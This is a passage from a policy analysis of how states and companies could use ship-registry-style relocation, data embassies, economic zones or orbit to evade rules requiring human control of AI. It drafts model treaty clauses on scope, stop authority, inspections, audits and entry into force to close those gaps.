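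Without a clause like Article 21, some NATO members might not have joined the treaty, because they plan to fight alongside the United States. But the same wording would be weak in a treaty on autonomous weapons. A commander could ask an American unit to "clear the area" and let it choose between a piloted aircraft and a swarm of autonomous drones. The commander would not have expressly requested the swarm or had exclusive control over the choice. The commander could even supply the target data without breaching this limit on requests.

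The bans also affected countries that never joined. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The effect was weaker in a large war. Russia used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.

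Public disapproval would probably restrain autonomous weapons less than it restrains mines and cluster munitions. Campaigners can photograph a mine or an unexploded bomblet and trace it to its maker. A drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one that a soldier steered, so campaigners would find it hard to prove which state had broken the norm.

### Why inspectors cannot board a warship

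Unlike commercial ships, warships and other government ships on non-commercial service keep their immunity in foreign ports. The safety treaties that port inspectors enforce also generally exclude them.

In 2012, a court in Ghana detained the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, in port at the request of an investment fund to which Argentina owed money. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release the ship, and it left within days. A port state may refuse to admit a warship, and a coastal state may order one that ignores its laws to leave its waters, but neither may send inspectors aboard without the flag state's consent.

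A crewless naval vessel may not count as a warship under UNCLOS, which defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and its crew under military discipline. But its owner can still claim immunity for it as a government ship. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States said the drone had sovereign immunity, and China returned it five days later without accepting that claim.

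Even an inspector with permission to board might learn little, because autonomy can be a software setting that the crew changes after the inspector leaves. Inspections of military equipment also need advance consent in a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides this consent, and its inspectors visit military sites as well as factories. But they look for substances and equipment, which are easier to verify than how much a person controls a weapon.

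### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's draft law

A state that offers shelter gives up some of its authority over a place or a set of data. In a data embassy, for example, a country stores its data abroad but under its own law. Estonia opened the first one in Luxembourg after a 2017 agreement, so that its government could keep working if an attack destroyed its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

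Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would extend this idea to businesses. It describes three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and the law of a guest country would apply. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider would serve customers whose data came under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. That state's courts could issue orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them.

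A data embassy can bring strict rules into the host country as easily as lenient ones. If Germany were the guest country, German and EU law could apply at a data embassy in Riyadh. If the guest country had no human-control rule, a company using the embassy might avoid any that Saudi Arabia later adopted. The EU AI Act would still cover any high-risk system the company supplied to customers in the Union.

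Enforcement would become harder. A French authority that wanted the company's logs might have to ask the guest country's courts, which would then need Saudi help. In a private hub, immunity could keep out Saudi inspectors as well. There is no documented case of anyone using a data embassy to avoid a human-control rule. The existing ones hold government records to keep them safe.

### Special economic zones

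Many countries have zones with lower taxes or simpler customs rules, and some also let a zone make its own laws. One such zone, the Chinese city of Shenzhen, has already used this power to relax a human-control rule. Its regulation on automated vehicles, which took effect in August 2022, allows fully autonomous cars to operate without a driver, but only in areas and on roads that the city's traffic police designate. China's national traffic law had made no provision for such cars.

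The government responsible for the roads ran this experiment openly, and the exemption applies only within the designated area. As with the robotaxi rules in Texas, a company has to operate there to benefit.

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets a business in a regulated industry choose the rules of one of several foreign countries or propose its own. The American biotech start-up Minicircle used the zone to offer an experimental gene therapy without approval from the US drug regulator. A company could try something similar with medical software that treats patients without a doctor's approval, though no such case is documented. This arrangement may not last. Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones in 2022, its Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2024, and Próspera's backers have claimed almost 11 billion dollars in compensation.

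Zones can also be stricter than the country around them. In 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own civil and commercial law, added a regulation on autonomous systems that process personal data. Companies that use such systems for high-risk processing must appoint an officer to oversee the systems. A financial centre needs the trust of foreign banks and regulators, so, like an established ship registry, it has a reason to be careful.

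### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit is outside every country's territory, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers it keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

This resembles the flag system, except that a ship can join any open registry, while only a "launching state" may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several, they agree on which one registers it. An owner who wants a permissive registry therefore has to involve the state that runs it before the launch, perhaps by buying the launch through a company there. Selling the satellite later does not let the new owner's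 country register it unless that country was also a launching state.

A small state also takes a larger risk with a spacecraft than with a ship, because launching states must pay for damage that their space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Even so, in 2021 Rwanda applied for radio frequencies on behalf of a foreign private operator for a planned network of more than 300,000 satellites. The application was not an attempt to avoid supervision, but it shows that a company can find a small state to act for it in space.

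Most orbital data centres are still tests or plans. A Chinese group launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network in May 2025. That November, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip and used it to run and train small AI models. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. The companies give abundant solar power as their main reason. None is known to have chosen orbit to avoid a human-control rule.

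Putting a system in orbit would not avoid most such rules. The satellite's operators, ground stations and customers are all on Earth, and rules tied to the market or the output would still apply. But a rule tied to the machine's location might not. Article VIII allows the registering state to apply its law to the satellite but does not automatically extend every domestic statute into space, so a court might decide that a law covering only systems operated "in" a country does not cover a satellite. A drafter can prevent this by stating that the rule also applies to space objects on the country's register.

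## Writing treaty clauses that survive relocation

A country can already apply its own law to foreign systems used in its market, as the EU does. A treaty can also give it access to people and records abroad, and set a common standard so that companies can't use one market to win concessions from another. The model clauses below assume that the treaty covers only civilian systems and sets the standard itself, including how many systems one person may supervise. Maritime law, by contrast, leaves the equivalent choice, crew size, to the flag state.

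### Deciding which systems the treaty covers

The first clause should cover a system based on its use and effects as well as its registration, so that merely registering it in another country does not exempt it from the treaty.

> This treaty applies to a system if its operator should expect someone to use the system or its output in a member state, or should expect the system's decisions to significantly affect a person there. It also applies if the system or its operator is registered in a member state. A decision that draws strongly on a system's output counts as output, whoever signs it.

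The wording on output has a precedent in the EU AI Act. The wording on affected people goes further and would cover applicants in Spain whom a Singapore bank ranks for a job in Singapore. The last sentence uses the test from the SCHUFA credit-scoring judgment to deal with companies that put a person abroad between the machine and the customer.

Such a clause can be lawful and still fail politically. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from its airports, including emissions outside European airspace. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the scheme, but China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. Before the year ended, the European Commission proposed suspending the scheme for intercontinental flights.

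The second clause prevents owners from gaining an advantage by registering outside the treaty.

> Members apply the same standard to systems from non-member states as to their own.

This clause follows the shipping rule of "no more favourable treatment". Because it requires "the same" treatment, it also prevents members from being stricter with foreigners, which matters under trade law. It cannot affect business between two non-members.

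### Naming someone who can stop the system

An authority needs a person it can order to act.

> Before a system enters service, its operator must name a natural person in a member state who has the authority and technical means to stop the system, or a company there that keeps such a person on duty. If the operator names nobody suitable, the duty falls on the people who ultimately own or control the operator. Limited liability is no defence to a breach of this duty.

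The AI Act's authorised representative is a partial precedent. The representative keeps documents and answers the authorities but does not need the power to switch anything off.

If a treaty requires operators to name a person in a member state who can stop the system, an operator could comply on paper by hiring an agent who represents thousands of others. One office building in Wilmington, Delaware, is the registered address of more than a quarter of a million companies. Inspectors should ask the named person to stop the system while they watch, and the treaty should limit how many systems one person can answer for. Some trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbid members from requiring foreign service suppliers to have a local office. Letting the operator choose any member state reduces the conflict with these agreements but does not remove it.

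### Inspecting supervisors and sharing the results

The people who supervise a system may work in a different country from its users, so inspectors need a right of entry there.

> A member admits another member's inspectors within 24 hours to any place on its territory where people supervise a covered system. Inspectors may copy logs and test the supervisors with planted errors. Members enter the results in a common database under the name of the operator's real owner.

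The 24-hour limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Under the draft, "challenge inspections" of suspected sites would need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, though each would also gather intelligence on the other.

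The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this veto. An inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member has ever requested one, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. Routine inspections with a yearly quota, as in the Paris port system, would not single out any state.

Software also lacks a permanent identifier like a ship's IMO number. A hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. Listing results under the real owner is more durable, but only if company registers identify that owner.

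### Auditing and ranking the regulators

Members need to know whether each other's regulators do their job.

> Every four years, an independent body checks whether each member's regulator has the law, staff and money to apply this treaty, and whether it does so. A company from a country that fails this check may still qualify by proving its own compliance.

Aviation has the best-developed system for holding countries to shared standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national authorities enforce ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet them and can restrict airlines from countries whose regulators do not.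 China and the EU have related policies.

The FAA passes or fails each country. Airlines from a country that fails can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico failed in May 2021 and regained its rating in September 2023. Until then, its well-run airlines faced the same restriction as its other airlines, while American airlines could still add routes to Mexico. The last sentence of the model clause is meant to prevent this.

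Trager and colleagues propose extending the aviation model to AI through jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to be certified itself. Countries normally have to act together to enforce rules, but under this condition they would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which should reduce the risk of international inspectors leaking trade secrets.

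In support, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review that they say found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. That finding was mainly about treaties that govern trade and finance, so it is weaker support for adding trade bans to a safety treaty. The review did find that enforcement mechanisms could make other treaties more effective.

Certification suits human-control rules less well than it suits aviation. An airline has one main national regulator, but an AI service may have its developer, servers and reviewers in three countries, and it is unclear which of them needs the certificate. Customs officers also cannot tell whether somebody designed a toy with uncertified AI. Audit results would work better as a reason to inspect a country's companies more often, much as ports inspect ships more often when their flag state has a poor rating.

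Published rankings would put pressure on weak regulators between audits.

> The audit body publishes a yearly table of inspection results by country of registration, with the number of inspections and how inspectors chose them.

The Paris flag lists are the precedent, and Sierra Leone's effort to leave the grey list shows that registries take them seriously. But rankings expose their compilers to pressure. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after inquiries into altered data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. An outside statistician should be able to recalculate the table from the raw records.

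### Appeals, help for small states and withdrawal

Inspectors will sometimes exclude a sound system by mistake.

> An operator may appeal against exclusion to an independent tribunal, which decides within 30 days. The exclusion stays in force until the tribunal decides. If the member had no reasonable grounds for the exclusion, a common fund pays most of the operator's proven losses and the member pays the rest.

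After the *Saiga* case, Guinea had to pay Saint Vincent about 2.1 million dollars for wrongly arresting the ship. An AI service wrongly excluded from a market could lose more. In a hypothetical case, a service that earns 50 million dollars a year in a market would lose about 4 million if it were excluded for 30 days. A small regulator liable for the whole sum might never exclude anyone. If the fund paid the whole sum, however, members would have less reason to be careful.

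Small states also need money and expertise to take part.

> A member may ask the treaty body to inspect on its behalf, free of charge. Nobody whose income depends on the number of registrations may carry out these inspections.

Trager and colleagues similarly propose that their organisation monitor companies for states that want the service. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has had a fund for poorer members since 1990. It also restricts trade with non-members, and every UN member has joined. A state could take the help and keep selling registrations to anyone, so continued help should depend on its audit results.

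The last clause slows a member's departure.

> A member may leave after 12 months' notice. It must complete inspections and claims that began before it left.

Scher and colleagues note that a state must give 90 days' notice to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year's notice to leave the Outer Space Treaty. Their own draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. They concede that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal effective, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

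Companies would gain less from a country's withdrawal from a human-control treaty, because their systems would still have to meet the treaty's standard to be sold in member countries. Members would mainly lose inspectors' access to supervisors in the departing country. Operators could move their supervisors there during the notice period, so members should make sales conditional on inspectors keeping that access.

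### Choosing when the treaty takes effect

Many maritime treaties take effect only once states with a set share of world shipping tonnage have joined. This protects shipowners in the first member states from competitors who avoid the costs of complying, but it gives states with large ship registers a decisive say in whether the treaty takes effect.

In 2009, IMO adopted the Hong Kong Convention, which sets standards for scrapping ships. According to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*, the convention could take effect only after at least 15 states had joined, with 40% of the world's merchant tonnage and ship-recycling capacity equal to 3% of their combined fleets. Liberia and Bangladesh joined on the same day in June 2023, and the convention took effect two years later. According to Seatrade Maritime, Liberia's joining met the tonnage requirement and Bangladesh's met the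 recycling requirement.

With both countries, members had 45.81% of world tonnage, according to the classification society Bureau Veritas. Without Liberia's roughly 15 points, they would have had only about 30%. The recycling condition gave similar leverage to the few countries that scrap most ships, and it became harder to meet whenever a large flag state joined. Bureau Veritas' figures imply a combined fleet of about 720 million gross tons, which required 21.6 million tons of recycling capacity, and members had 23.8 million.

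A higher threshold would give registers more power. To reach 40% of the world fleet without Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, a treaty would now need states with 72% of the remaining fleet. A treaty requiring 60% could not take effect unless at least one of the three joined.

| What an AI treaty could count | Who gains leverage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Small states, including any that sell registrations | The treaty may start without a large market |
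| AI companies registered | Permissive registers | A state gains votes by admitting more companies |
| Computing capacity | The United States, then China | One country can block the treaty |
| Advanced chip production | Taiwan above all | Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state |
| Share of the world economy | The United States, the EU and China | Large markets may write rules that suit themselves |

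About 75% of the computing performance in a 2025 dataset of large AI clusters, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, was in the United States. At that share, any computing threshold above 25% would give the United States a veto. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it does for the nuclear treaty, but it is unclear whether such a declaration would count towards a threshold.

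An entry-into-force threshold based on economic output suits a human-control treaty best, because the treaty would be enforced mainly through access to customers. The EU countries, Japan and Britain together produce about a quarter of world output, so they could meet a threshold of ten states with 20% of the world economy. The treaty could then take effect without the United States or China, though it would depend on the EU joining.

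### What existing designs would achieve

Governments have adopted only one of these designs, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries that join the convention must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks (Council of Europe, 2024), but it sets no minimum for human supervision. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and may change its choice at any time. A government could therefore loosen its approach without leaving the convention. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

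Norway chose to apply the principles of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Data Phoenix. The EU is not a member state and none of its 27 countries had signed separately, so those three must come from members such as Norway or Britain.

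MIRI's draft is far stricter, but it aims instead to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also proposed a moratorium, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A hiring tool on an eight-chip server would fall below MIRI's limit, so these inspections would not reveal whether anyone supervised it.

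| | Council of Europe convention | Jurisdictional certification | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on human control | Adequate oversight, undefined | Depends on standards that members still have to write | None specific |
| Who checks | Members follow up on each other | An international body audits countries | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Pressure on non-members | None | Import bans and perhaps chip controls | No large chip clusters, and force as a last resort |
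| Status | One ratification | Proposal | Proposal |

### Would trade law allow members to exclude a system?

A company's home government could challenge an exclusion at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The closest precedent is the Shrimp-Turtle dispute. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

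In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but ruled against the way the United States had applied one. The United States had demanded essentially the same turtle-protection programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants, and gave countries seeking certification no proper hearing or appeal. It had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

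A blanket ban on AI from uncertified countries could repeat several of these mistakes. The appeal clause and a company's right to prove its own compliance would help avoid them. The treaty should also accept other methods of supervision that catch errors equally well.

Most AI services fall under a separate WTO agreement on services, whose market-access duties apply only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. The agreement's general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, health or privacy, among other aims, but none mentions human control. A government would have to link its rule to one of these aims and show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. An exporter could argue that human review after a complaint is enough. The exporter could also cite Ben Green's finding that overseers mostly cannot do what policies ask of them, so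 the government would need evidence that its kind of supervision works.

Even a government that lost might not have to change its rule soon. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and an appeal to it can leave a ruling unresolved.

### Poorer states and powerful ones

Poorer states could object that rich countries would use the treaty to protect their own companies. Compliance costs burden a small exporter in Nairobi more than Google, and Mexico's experience shows how exclusion can benefit competitors. Free inspections and longer deadlines would partly answer this objection. Poorer states should also help write the standard, and Trager and colleagues want countries without leading AI companies to sit on the governing board. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the stricter AI rules themselves, so poorer countries would not necessarily be the ones to fail an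 audit.

Refusal by a major AI power would be harder to overcome. The clauses would still cover an American or Chinese company that sold in members' markets, but its government could retaliate, as the American and Chinese governments both did over airline emissions. Members would be safer if they started with narrow uses, such as hiring and credit, and had enough customers between them that companies preferred to comply. Lancieri and colleagues think rivalry over AI rules may lead clubs of countries with similar interests to push for harmonisation, but warn that differing interests and high stakes will hinder such efforts. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary.

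### Does competition between jurisdictions improve rules?

Some people think governments should compete for AI companies. Human Progress' July 2025 article *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* compares this to Burger King opening across the street from McDonald's. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, and warns that American licensing could drive AI away, just as ships left the American register. Competition can expose a slow or pointless rule, and a single global standard could spread a mistake everywhere.

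In the restaurant comparison, a diner who chooses badly eats the bad meal. But a shipowner who picks a lax flag leaves much of the risk to the crew and the coast, and a job applicant has no say in where the company that ranks them is registered. Competition is more likely to improve rules when the people who bear the risk can choose, or when outsiders can refuse the worst performers, as ports do with ships. Estonia's place on the list also weakens the case for relocating to escape regulation, because the EU AI Act applies there.

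The model clauses would leave countries free to compete on tax, quick registration, research funding and methods of supervision. They would remove only the advantage countries gain by requiring less human control from companies that serve people elsewhere.

### Three cases

Suppose a company based outside the treaty's member states runs a hiring service on servers in its own country, employs reviewers in Manila, and sells the service to the hospital group in Lyon. France is a member and the Philippines is not. The treaty applies because the hospital group uses the output in France, and the company must name someone in a member state who can stop the service. French inspectors have no right to enter the Manila office, so France would have to make access to it a condition of sale. France could also test the service with fictitious applications. If the company refuses, France can bar the hospital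 group from using the service. The treaty would also cover the Singapore bank that ranks applicants in Spain, but if the bank has no business in any member state, Spain can't pressure it by withholding market access.

In the second case, an AI system manages a lending company registered in a non-member state. Its only owner lives in Canada and its borrowers live in Portugal, both member states. The company names no one who can stop the software, so the duty falls on the owner. Canada can enforce that duty, and limited liability does not protect the owner. If the owner splits the business into 100 companies, the shared database still lists them together. All of this depends on knowing who the owner is. If a chain of shell companies conceals the owner, Portugal can order banks to block repayments, but it may never find anyone who can stop the software.

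The third case is a downloaded model with no provider. If an insurer in Warsaw uses it to decide claims, Poland can treat the insurer as the operator. The insurer has staff it can name, records that Poland can inspect and a licence that Poland can revoke, so the model's origin hardly matters. But an anonymous operator could run the same model on a rented server in a non-member state, take payment in cryptocurrency and name nobody. This would break several clauses. Members could block the website and ask the server's owner to cut the operator off, but the operator could rent another server the same day.
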